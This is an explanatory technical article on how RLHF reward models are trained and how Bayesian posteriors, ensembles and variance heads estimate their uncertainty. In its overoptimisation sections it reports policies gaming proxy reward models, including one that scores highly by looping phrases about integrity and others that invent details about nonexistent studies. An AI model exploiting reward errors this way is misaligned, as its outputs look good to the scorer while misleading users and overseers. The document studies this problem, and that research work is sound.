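# Bayesian uncertainty estimation for reward models learned from human feedback

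## How reward models are trained and how optimisation exposes their errors

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers use it where quality is easier to recognise than to write down as a rule, as with a good summary or a helpful answer. Raters compare responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score, and the language model then learns to produce responses that score highly. Bayesian uncertainty estimation adds a measure of how far the raters' comparisons support each score.

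### From comparisons to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes what became the standard version of the pipeline, which OpenAI used to produce its InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors first wrote example responses for the language model GPT-3 to imitate. For each of about 33,000 prompts, they then ranked four to nine sampled responses from best to worst, and the team fitted a reward model with 6 billion parameters to these rankings. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusted the language model, known in this role as the policy, so that its responses earned higher rewards.

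A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, but the pairs are not independent evidence. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together prevented the overfitting.

To get from choices to scores, the pipeline needs an assumption about how raters choose. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It sets the probability that a rater prefers response y₁ to response y₂, given prompt x, at

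P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the reward and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of three points gives 0.95. The probabilities depend only on differences in reward, so adding a constant to the reward of every response does not change them. The zero of the scale is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted the rewards so that the contractors' own responses averaged zero.

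Training is a maximum-likelihood fit: it looks for the parameters θ that make the recorded choices most probable. In practice the optimiser minimises the average, over N comparisons, of the negative log probability of each choice,

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where y⁺ is the response that the rater preferred and y⁻ the other one. A pair with tied scores adds 0.69 to the sum, a pair in the right order by three points adds 0.05, and a pair in the wrong order by three points adds 3.05. The fit ends with one set of parameters. Other settings might explain the comparisons nearly as well and yet score a new response quite differently, but the procedure keeps no trace of them.

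In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained 3 to 10 copies of each reward model from different random seeds and kept the copy that did best on validation data. They did this because the order of the data and the random starting weights of the last layer both affected the result.

That last layer is called the head, and the rest of the network is the backbone. The backbone is a pretrained language model without its next-word prediction layer. It turns the prompt and response into a feature vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and the head turns that vector into a reward, usually as a weighted sum with one weight per feature. The division matters for uncertainty because the head may have two thousand weights while the backbone has billions, so many calculations are feasible for the head but not for the whole network.

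Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps each pretrained weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds a trainable product BA, in which B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix and a rank of 8, this reduces the number of trainable parameters from 4.2 million to about 33,000.

### Two ways of using the score

The simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. This does not train the policy further, but the returned responses follow a different distribution from the policy's own. Researchers usually measure the distance between the two with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, averaged over responses from the new distribution. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

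For best-of-n, Stiennon and colleagues gave the divergence as

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula can be derived from how the responses rank. Let u be the share of the policy's possible responses that score no higher than the chosen one. For a single random draw, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, its density is n·u^(n−1), which is also the ratio of new to old probability. The average of log u under that density is −1/n, so the divergence, which is the average log ratio, is log n − (n − 1)/n. It grows slowly with n, from 0.6 nats at n = 4 to 4.5 at n = 256 and about 10 at n = 60,000.

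*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence. Its counterexample to exact equality is a policy with two equally likely outputs. The true divergence for this policy cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69, however large n becomes, while the formula grows without limit. The two values are nearly equal for long texts, where any particular response is very improbable and the n samples rarely contain repeats.

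The other way is to train the policy itself. The objective rewards high scores and charges for movement away from the starting policy π₀:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The coefficient β sets the price of moving. This KL-regularised objective has an exact solution,

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. The appendix of *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives it by rewriting the objective as a constant minus β times the divergence between π and this solution. That divergence is zero only when the two are identical, so nothing else can do better. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible text, and PPO therefore only approaches the optimum by gradual steps.

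Under the same formula, overrating one response by an amount e multiplies the optimal policy's odds of choosing it over any correctly scored response by exp(e/β). Stiennon and colleagues used β = 0.05 in their main runs. With that value, an error of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 7, and an error of 0.5 by about 22,000. Real training stops well short of the optimum, but it shifts the odds in the same direction.

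### Overoptimisation and the gold reward model

A response can get a high score because it is good or because the reward model overestimates its quality. Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning both favour high scores whatever the cause, and the more strongly they optimise, the more the high scores are due to error. Reward overoptimisation occurs when responses get worse as their scores under the learned reward model rise.

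Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation policies against one reward model with progressively weaker KL penalties and asked human raters to compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the raters' preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with human preference.

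Tracing such curves in detail takes many human labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the need for them with a design that later experiments have reused many times. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and the team trained smaller "proxy" reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised policies against a proxy and graded the outputs with the gold model. Because the gold model can score any response automatically, they could measure the gap between the apparent and the true reward at every stage.

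The proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose and then fell. The team found that the gold score followed d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are fitted constants. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so the gold score declined more slowly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

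The reason the gold score falls, rather than levelling off, affects what an uncertainty estimate has to detect. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, selecting on the proxy selects partly on noise. Each extra point of proxy score then brings only Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)) of a point in gold score, so with equal variances half the apparent gain is real. Because the gold score never declines under this model, Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to a different failure. Optimisation moves the policy towards responses unlike any in the reward model's training data, where the patterns the reward model learned no longer hold. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy will keep favouring length after it stops helping.

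*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme case from its version of the experiment. When prompted for an example of a company that gives back to the community, an overtrained policy produced a long loop of phrases about ensuring integrity, compliance and quality. The proxy scored this response 7.1, while the gold model scored it −0.9.

The gold score does not always fall. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with newer models and used the average of two gold models as the true score. Under a standard KL penalty, the gold score levelled off and stayed level, but 41% to 66% of the rise in proxy score, measured in standard deviations, had no matching rise in gold score. Gao and colleagues had found that a KL penalty did not improve the gold score attainable at a given divergence and worked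 much like early stopping. The two results are consistent if the penalty stops the policy before the gold score starts to fall, and Wang and colleagues did see a small decline in an exploratory run with a looser penalty. A KL penalty limits the policy's movement by the same rule everywhere, whether or not the reward model is reliable where the policy is moving.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design is limited because the gold model is a network rather than a person. If raters choose answers that only look right, a gold model trained on their choices will repeat the mistake, and the experiment's results will treat it as correct. Proxy and gold models may also share errors because they come from similar pretraining, in which case the measured gap between their scores is too small.

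### What one score hides

Accuracy on held-out comparisons, the usual check on a reward model, is a poor guide to which of its errors optimisation will expose. Wang and colleagues matched two proxy reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, at 79.8% accuracy on held-out pairs from the same pool. They then asked the policies trained against each proxy about studies, laws and novels that do not exist. Policies trained against the Qwen proxy invented details in 97% to 100% of cases. Those trained against the Llama proxy did so in 17% to 30%, but they left most ordinary factual questions unanswered. Before this training, the policies already invented details in 83% and 95% of cases, so the Qwen proxy made an existing fault slightly worse, while the Llama proxy replaced it with another.

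Those proxies had different backbones and different amounts of training data. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, removed these differences. They built ten reward models the same way, with the same data and settings, and had all ten score one correct answer to the question "who created Superman". The scores varied widely. Across four sets of test prompts, covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning, the variance of the ten scores for a preferred response ranged from about 3 to 14, with a mean above 4. A variance of 4 is a standard deviation of two points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that scores two points higher than another has an 88% chance of being preferred, compared with 50% when the scores are equal.

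Some of that spread could be harmless, since the zero of the scale is arbitrary and each model might have added its own constant to every score. Banerjee and Gopalan checked for this by computing the difference in score between the preferred and the rejected response, which cancels any such constant. The differences also varied from model to model.

The ten models were linear heads on one shared network. The team trained one copy of Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, on about 50,000 comparisons, stopped early, froze the backbone and trained ten heads of 2,048 weights each on top of it. All ten heads use the same features and share any error in them, which suggests that ten fully separate models might well disagree more. On the other hand, with a frozen backbone the loss is convex in a head's weights, so it has no separate local minima where different heads could end up. Heads trained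 to completion would come close to agreeing wherever the comparisons determine the weights. Part of the spread therefore probably reflects random starting weights and unfinished training rather than a shortage of evidence.

A single reward model's score reflects both the human comparisons and accidents of training, such as the starting weights and the stopping time. A score of 4 that the comparisons support looks the same as one that arose by accident, and a policy optimised for high scores will find both kinds. Bayes' rule offers a way to separate them by keeping every reward function that fits the comparisons and weighting each by how well it fits. This addresses how strongly the data support the score of a given response, which maximum likelihood leaves unanswered.

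## The posterior distribution over reward functions

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over reward functions, and updates it using the raters' choices to produce the posterior. A reward function assigns a score to every pair of prompt and response. In practice, each setting of the reward model's parameters θ determines one reward function, so a prior over θ is also a prior over reward functions.

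### Bayes' rule for comparisons

The likelihood of a reward function r is the probability it gives to the choices that the raters actually made. If those choices are independent once r is fixed, the likelihood is a product of Bradley-Terry probabilities over the dataset D, and Bayes' rule reads

p(r | D) ∝ p(r) · ∏ σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

The sign ∝ stands for a constant that makes the posterior sum to one. Maximum-likelihood training uses the same product, but keeps only the reward function that makes it largest. To predict a new comparison from the posterior, one averages the Bradley-Terry probability over all reward functions, weighting each by its posterior probability. The result is the posterior predictive,

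P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | D) = ∫ σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) p(r | D) dr.

Suppose the reward gap d between responses A and B can only be −2, 0 or 2, with equal prior probability, and raters choose A in all three comparisons.

| Gap d | Prior | Chance that A wins once | Chance that A wins three times | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.333 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.154 |
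| 2 | 0.333 | 0.881 | 0.683 | 0.844 |

Since the priors are equal, dividing the fourth column by its sum, 0.810, gives the posterior. The predictive probability that A wins a fourth time is 0.002 × 0.119 + 0.154 × 0.5 + 0.844 × 0.881, or about 0.82. Using only the most probable gap would give 0.88. The average is lower mainly because there is still a 15% chance that the responses are equally good and A won by chance.

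With unrestricted maximum likelihood, the estimate of d is infinite, because σ(d)³ rises towards 1 as d grows. The fitted model then predicts with certainty that A will win again.

In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) trace both overfitting and overoptimisation of reward models to this behaviour. In their example, three options have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Raters compare the first option with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. The third option has a 0.27 probability of winning that one comparison, and if it does, maximum likelihood places its reward infinitely far above the first's. A policy optimised against this estimate then chooses the third option, whose true reward is 0. Under the three-value prior above, a single win would imply only a 0.69 chance of winning again. The example exaggerates the problem because each option has its own independent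 reward parameter. In a reward model, responses share features and training stops early, so the scores stay finite, but their size depends partly on when training stops.

A prior prevents the divergence, and its width matters when there are few data. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) recommends a logistic prior for ranking competitors, equivalent to giving each one a fictitious win and a fictitious loss against an average opponent. If this prior is placed directly on the gap between A and B, three wins out of three become four out of five, and the predictive probability is 0.80. This is close to 0.82 partly because the two priors have similar widths. Widening the allowed gaps to −4, 0 and 4 would raise the 0.82 to 0.93. *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons* (Whelan, 2017) checked proposed priors against four requirements,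 including that swapping or removing competitors should not affect the inference. Independent Gaussian priors on the log strengths, which play the role of rewards, met all four. Such requirements narrow down a prior's shape but do not determine its width.

### Offsets and correlations

The zero of the reward scale is arbitrary and can differ from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* proves that adding any function f(x) of the prompt to the reward leaves all preference probabilities unchanged. The optimal policy also stays the same, because the factor exp(f(x)/β) multiplies the weight of every response and cancels against the normalizer Z(x). For example, one reward function might score every answer to a chemistry question ten points above every response to a poetry prompt, and another might do the reverse. If the two functions agree on the reward differences between responses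 to the same prompt, comparisons of those responses cannot distinguish them.

Comparisons depend only on the difference between rewards, so they cannot remove all the variance of a raw score. Take two responses to one prompt, with independent Gaussian priors of variance 4 on their rewards. The sum and the difference of the rewards are then independent, each with variance 8. Suppose raters compare the pair so many times that the difference is known exactly. The sum still has variance 8, because no comparison depends on it. Each reward is half the sum plus or minus half the difference, so each keeps a variance of 2 (a standard deviation of 1.4), which comes entirely from the prior and remains however many more comparisons the raters make.

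The raters have nevertheless settled the question of which response is better. The posterior registers this as a correlation: the two rewards now rise and fall together. The uncertainty about a gap is

Var(r_A − r_B) = Var(r_A) + Var(r_B) − 2 Cov(r_A, r_B),

which in the example is 2 + 2 − 4 = 0. Error bars on single scores leave out the covariance. A reader who treated the two scores as independent would give the gap a standard deviation of 2.

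*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, computes bounds on preference probabilities from a separate reward interval for each response. The upper bound pairs the highest plausible reward of one response with the lowest plausible reward of the other. This in effect assumes that the two errors always have opposite signs. With intervals of one standard deviation, the bounds for the settled pair above would be 0.30 and 0.99, although the raters' comparisons have fixed the probability at 0.88. Such bounds are conservative, but they can discard most of the information in the comparisons.

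The offset causes a second problem when researchers compare several reward models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out that if the models have different constants for the same prompt, the median or minimum of their scores has no meaning. They pull the offset towards zero by adding a small penalty on the square of r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻) for each training pair. This is a convention, much like setting the average reward to zero, and adds no information about quality. Labels on single responses would add such information. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) use labels for whether a response clears each of two quality thresholds. They need two thresholds because their model also learns how noisy each response's reward is. With the fixed noise of the Bradley-Terry model, one threshold would be enough to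 determine the offset.

Correlations also determine how a comparison changes the estimates for other items. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) shows that, under a Gaussian belief about many items, comparing items i and j moves the expected reward of any other item k in proportion to Cov(r_k, r_i) − Cov(r_k, r_j). If i wins, the estimate therefore rises for responses that resemble i and falls for responses that resemble j, including responses that no rater has seen.

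Predictions about several comparisons at once depend on the same structure. Before any data arrive in the three-value example, A has a 0.5 chance of winning one comparison and a 0.35 chance of winning two in a row. The second figure is higher than 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 because a first win makes a second more likely. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) argues that decision quality depends on such joint predictions. In its tests, clear differences between methods appeared once it graded ten predictions together instead of one at a time.

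### What an exact posterior would provide

With little data, an exact posterior would give moderate predictions that are correct on average. Suppose that raters judge many pairs whose reward gaps are −2, 0 and 2 in equal numbers. Among the pairs where A wins the first three comparisons, A will win the fourth 82% of the time, as the posterior predicts. This agreement is guaranteed only if the prior matches how gaps vary across pairs and the Bradley-Terry model correctly describes how raters choose.

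Uncertainty would also widen for responses unlike those in the training data, where optimisation tends to expose a reward model's errors. There is evidence that reward models trained on the same comparisons can disagree about such responses. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed and fine-tuned each five times on the same comparisons of summaries. At the largest size, the 25 reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy on held-out pairs, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet two models from different pretraining runs picked different winners from 16 candidate summaries more than half the time. Near-ties among the candidates may explain part of this, but the models' rankings also diverged further as reinforcement learning moved the policy away from its starting point.

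The posterior is wider for responses unlike those in the training comparisons only if the prior allows the reward to vary there. For a linear head with weights w, the difference in reward between two responses is w · (z_A − z_B), where z_A and z_B are their feature vectors. The variance of this difference is large when the features differ in a direction that the training comparisons did not cover. If the backbone maps an unusual response to familiar features, the posterior will be narrow and possibly wrong.

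The posterior after one batch of comparisons is the prior for the next, so new evidence would not require retraining from scratch. If B wins the fourth comparison in the example, the three posterior probabilities become 0.010, 0.430 and 0.560. Updating the original prior on all four results at once gives the same probabilities, as does updating on them in any other order. This requires that people's standards stay the same over time and that the comparisons are independent given the reward function.

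Splitting a ranking into pairs breaks the second condition. A ranking of nine responses can come out in 362,880 ways, which is about 18.5 bits of information, while its 36 pairs could carry 36 bits if they were independent. Multiplying 36 Bradley-Terry terms would therefore make the posterior too narrow. The Plackett-Luce model avoids this double counting by treating the ranking as eight successive choices of the best remaining response. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the extension of Bradley-Terry to rankings.

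Finally, a posterior can be used to estimate how informative a question will be before a rater answers it, because it gives the probability of each answer and how that answer would change the posterior. One measure of this is the expected fall in entropy, which describes how spread out the posterior is and is zero when one value is certain. In the example, the expected fall is 0.22 nats for the first comparison of A and B but only 0.05 for the fourth, so after three wins it is probably better to ask the rater about another pair. Choosing questions this way assumes that raters will answer as the model predicts and that reducing uncertainty about the reward leads to better decisions. The second assumption fails if the uncertainty is about two responses that nobody would use.

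The full posterior adds little over its mean when the aim is the best average result. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the policy with the best expected performance under the posterior is the optimal policy for the posterior's mean reward. The proof relies on a policy's value being linear in the reward. The KL-regularised objective is also linear in the reward, so the same conclusion holds for it. The spread of the posterior matters when the aim is different, such as protection against bad outcomes, or when there is time to collect more evidence before acting.

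### Where inference was nearly exact

Before language-model reward models, researchers obtained good approximations to the full posterior in several smaller settings. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, placed the prior directly on the reward function. Under a Gaussian process, the rewards of any finite set of items have a joint Gaussian distribution, and a kernel function sets their covariances according to how similar the items are. With a typical kernel, the reward of an item unlike anything in the data keeps its full prior variance. Instead of the sigmoid, the method uses the normal distribution function Φ, which has nearly the same shape, and it predicts

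P(A preferred to B | D) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(2s² + Σ_AA + Σ_BB − 2Σ_AB)),

where μ and Σ are the posterior means and covariances of the rewards and s² is the variance of the noise in the raters' judgement of each item. More uncertainty about the gap makes the denominator larger and pulls the prediction towards 0.5, and the covariance between the two items comes off, as it should.

Finding the most probable rewards in this model is a convex problem, and a Gaussian centred on the solution approximates the exact posterior. Computation grows with the cube of the number of distinct items and hardly at all with the number of comparisons. Chu and Ghahramani tested the method on five datasets with 100 to 1,000 training pairs each, and it made significantly fewer errors than a support vector machine on three of them. They also suggested choosing new comparisons by expected reduction in entropy, but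 left this to future work. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) uses the same predictive formula to match users with language models.

Ramachandran and Amir inferred reward functions from an expert's actions instead of comparisons, a problem known as inverse reinforcement learning. They argued for inferring a distribution over reward functions because behaviour rarely identifies just one. For example, an agent that keeps circling through the same three states may value any of them. In their likelihood, the probability of an action grows exponentially with the total future reward it leads to.

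Ramachandran and Amir explored the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which proposes small changes to the current reward function and accepts or rejects each one according to the ratio of the two posterior densities. The constant in Bayes' rule, which is hard to compute, cancels in this ratio. Over a long run, the chain visits reward functions in proportion to their posterior probability. Most of the computation goes into finding the optimal policy for each new reward function. In a small, finite problem, a slight change in the reward usually alters that policy only slightly, so a few quick corrections to the old policy are enough. For a problem with 16 states, they could compare the samples with the actual distribution of rewards that produced the same behaviour, and the two were very close. Few later studies have been able to check a posterior so directly. *Walking the Values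 in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extended MCMC to problems with continuous states.

Bayesian REX, which Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, comes closest to a modern reward model. It learns to play Atari games from ranked demonstrations, using the Bradley-Terry likelihood. This likelihood depends only on the total reward of each demonstration, so the method doesn't have to compute a policy to evaluate it. A neural network first learns 64 features of the game screen. The method then freezes the network and runs MCMC over the 64 weights of a linear head. Since each demonstration's features never change, the program sums them once, and testing a new set of weights takes only a few multiplications. With 66 comparisons, a laptop drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes, whereas the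 older approach would have needed more than ten hours on a graphics processor for a single sample.

In the game Beam Rider, Brown and colleagues used samples from the posterior to detect a bad policy that the average reward would have favoured. The policy does nothing until the emulator times out after almost 100,000 steps, and its true score is zero. Its mean predicted return over the posterior was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best trained policy they compared it with. But at the 5th percentile of the posterior, its return was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the trained policy. The idle policy's return was so uncertain because a small uncertainty in the reward per step adds up over almost 100,000 steps.

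In Breakout, the same lower bound ranked the policies wrongly. A policy trained on the most probable reward function had a true score of 401, more than ten times that of the best demonstration, but its 5th percentile was −370. An idle policy that scored zero had a 5th percentile of 1.0. No demonstration had shown play as good as the first policy's, so the data could not rule out that such play was bad. A wide posterior indicates a lack of evidence, which can affect excellent responses as well as poor ones. When Brown and colleagues added one example of each policy to the ranking and ran the sampler again, the good policy's 5th percentile rose to 289 and the idle policy's fell to −13.5.

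Researchers still use posteriors over a small number of weights. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) infers how much weight different users give to named writing criteria. For story writing, a "Librarian" persona gave more weight to coherence and to avoiding purple prose, while a "Literary" persona gave more to imagery and elegance. Lower posterior uncertainty correlated with better results for the user in some combinations of task and data budget, but each correlation was computed from only six or seven personas.

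Fixing the features makes these posteriors practical to compute but limits the reward functions they can represent. Bayesian REX models uncertainty only in the 64 weights. If the frozen network does not encode something people care about, no setting of the weights can represent it, and the posterior may concentrate around a reward function that omits it.

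## Scarce data and rater disagreement as two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness or disagreement in the labels that remains however much data of the same kind researchers collect. As comparisons accumulate, the posterior narrows, but the next rater's answer can remain hard to predict. If raters find two responses equally good, a million comparisons will fix the probability of preferring the first at 0.5, but each answer will still be unpredictable. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster who may be certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may estimate it at 20% from little data.

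### Splitting the uncertainty about the next label

Let Y be 1 if the next rater prefers response A and 0 if the rater prefers B, and let p_θ be the probability that Y = 1 under the reward function with parameters θ. The variance of Y then splits into

Var(Y) = Var_θ(p_θ) + E_θ[p_θ(1 − p_θ)].

The first term is epistemic: it measures how much the probability varies across the posterior. The second is aleatoric: it is the variance that would remain if θ were known, averaged over the posterior. Entropy splits in the same way,

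H(Y) = I(Y; θ) + E_θ[H(Y | θ)],

where the mutual information I(Y; θ) is the expected fall in the posterior's entropy once the label arrives. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, derived both splits for Bayesian neural networks and used them to choose training data and to weigh risks.

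In the three-value example, the variance of the label before the first comparison is 0.25, of which 0.097 is epistemic. After A has won three comparisons, the variance of the fourth label is 0.147, of which 0.020 is epistemic and 0.127 aleatoric. The entropy of the fourth label is 0.47 nats, of which 0.05 is epistemic and 0.42 aleatoric.

The aleatoric term is itself an estimate. If the true gap is 2, its correct value is 0.105, and the estimate approaches that value only as the data grow. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) argues that averaging conditional entropies in this way makes little sense when the posterior expresses ignorance, and that mutual information measures divergence between hypotheses more than ignorance. For example, the mutual information is 0.19 nats if p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. It rises to 0.69 nats if p is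 either exactly 0 or exactly 1 with equal probability, although this posterior has ruled out everything in between. The higher value is useful for choosing questions, since one answer would determine p, but it is a poor measure of how little the data have established.

### Fixed rewards and random rewards

Under the plain Bradley-Terry model, each response has one fixed reward, and the only randomness is in the rater's choice. *RewardUQ* concludes that uncertainty about the reward itself is therefore purely epistemic. With unlimited comparisons, the posterior for the reward gap between two responses shrinks to a point even if raters split evenly, in which case the gap is zero.

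Other reward models treat the reward as random and draw it for each judgement from a normal distribution whose mean μ and standard deviation s depend on the response. Averaging over the draws flattens the sigmoid. When the means differ by 2 and s = 2 for both responses, the probability that a rater prefers the better response falls from 0.88 to 0.73.

A posterior with the same spread around a fixed but unknown gap would also predict 0.73, so distinguishing the two cases requires repeated comparisons. If the rewards vary from one judgement to the next, the better response wins both of two comparisons with probability 0.73², or 0.53. If the gap is fixed but unknown, the two wins are correlated and the probability is about 0.63.

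*Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) trains a head that outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each of several attributes, such as helpfulness. The training data are scores for single responses instead of comparisons. For a score R, maximum likelihood minimises log s + (R − μ)²/(2s²), and the best s² is the average squared error on similar responses. This variance includes both rater inconsistency and error in the predicted mean. More scores of the same kind would make the estimate of s² more accurate but would not shrink it to zero.

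Lou and colleagues also tried drawing a score from the distribution and minimising its squared error against the label R. The expected loss is then (R − μ)² + s², which always falls as s shrinks, and in training s fell to around 0.01. This version ranked responses better, scoring 92.9% against 91.7% on the RewardBench benchmark, but its variance no longer described the spread of the labels.

To measure epistemic uncertainty, Lou and colleagues trained three such models and took the largest difference between their rewards. They tested both measures on multiplication problems with random numbers, which they expected to be unfamiliar to the models. The disagreement between models grew, as intended, but so did the variance that each model predicted. That variance is supposed to measure aleatoric uncertainty, yet a multiplication problem has only one right answer. The variance rose because of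 how the network happens to extrapolate, and the training loss does not guarantee such a rise.

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learns a mean and a standard deviation for each response's reward from ordinary comparisons. The likelihood of a label is the sigmoid of the reward gap between the two responses, averaged over the gap's normal distribution. Extra variance lowers this likelihood when the means agree with the label and raises it when they disagree. The variance should therefore grow where labels contradict the means, and collecting more labels with the same inconsistency would not remove it. However, the sample code in the paper's appendix averages the log-sigmoid over random draws of the gap instead of taking the logarithm of the average sigmoid. Because the log-sigmoid is concave, extra variance always makes this loss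 worse, so training pushes the variance down for every pair.

Sun and colleagues then turn the distributions into an uncertainty score. They argue that a standard deviation of 10 means little if rewards lie 10,000 points apart, so they measure how much two reward distributions overlap:

overlap = √(2s₁s₂/(s₁² + s₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)²/(4(s₁² + s₂²))).

The overlap between two responses' distributions is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are well separated. A response's uncertainty is its average overlap with many other responses. In one test, reversing a growing share of the training labels raised uncertainty until half were reversed, then lowered it as the model learned the opposite preference. In another, uncertainty was 48% to 110% higher on mathematics, legal, Chinese and Japanese data than on familiar chat data.

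Neither result shows that the variances were informative, because the overlap also rises when the means move closer together, which happens when labels contradict each other. The measure also compares rewards across prompts, although the zero point of the reward scale can differ between prompts. Finally, a response with an unusually high mean overlaps with few others, so it counts as certain even if the high score is an error.

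Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, aim at disagreement explicitly. They call anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context", such as who the rater is or which instructions the rater followed. Their reward model predicts how a response's reward varies across hidden contexts. In the normally distributed version, the probability that A beats B is

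Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is again the normal distribution function. There is no separate sigmoid noise, so the variances must account for all the randomness in the labels. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number changes no prediction, which makes a variance meaningful only relative to the spread of the means. Siththaranjan and colleagues say plainly that the method does not model uncertainty from limited data, and that the distribution need not narrow to a point even with infinite data.

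They tested it on a dataset in which raters had judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. When trained on one half at a time, the model attributed 89% and 77% of the variance in reward to the responses themselves. That share fell to 53% when the model was trained on both halves without labels distinguishing them. The rest of the variance was its estimate of the effect of hidden context, which rose, as it should, when the halves were combined.

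### A population that disagrees

Suppose that 60% of raters choose A with probability 0.9 and the other 40% choose it with probability 0.1. The pooled probability is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, and a Bradley-Terry model fits a reward gap of 0.32. After 1,000 labels from different raters, the standard deviation of this estimate is about 0.06. The posterior shows a small advantage for A with little epistemic uncertainty, even though the two groups have strong, opposite preferences.

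The posterior would be the same if every rater chose A with probability 0.58. One label per rater cannot distinguish this uniform population from the divided one, but asking the same rater twice can. If the two answers are independent given the rater's group, a rater chooses A both times with probability 0.49 in the divided population and 0.34 in the uniform one.

The label variance in the divided population is 0.244. Within each group it is 0.090, and the other 0.154 comes from differences between the groups. Collecting more labels of the same kind would not remove that 0.154, but recording who gave each label could, because it would disappear if the reward model took the rater's group as an input. Which variance counts as aleatoric therefore depends on the information available to the model.

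Pooling also affects which response ranks highest. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with hidden context and unlimited comparisons of all pairs, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their average chance of beating the others, a voting rule called the Borda count. In their example, most users of a college-admissions assistant have high incomes and prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, so the reward model gives a lower score to responses that mention it. If mentioning the grant is worth −1 point to 80% of users and +10 to the rest, its average value is +1.2, but it loses 80% of comparisons. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, because comparisons do not record how strongly each person prefers one response to another.

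### Inference when raters differ

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, give all raters the same reward function but let their reliability vary:

P(rater x prefers A to B) = σ(c(x) · (r_A − r_B)).

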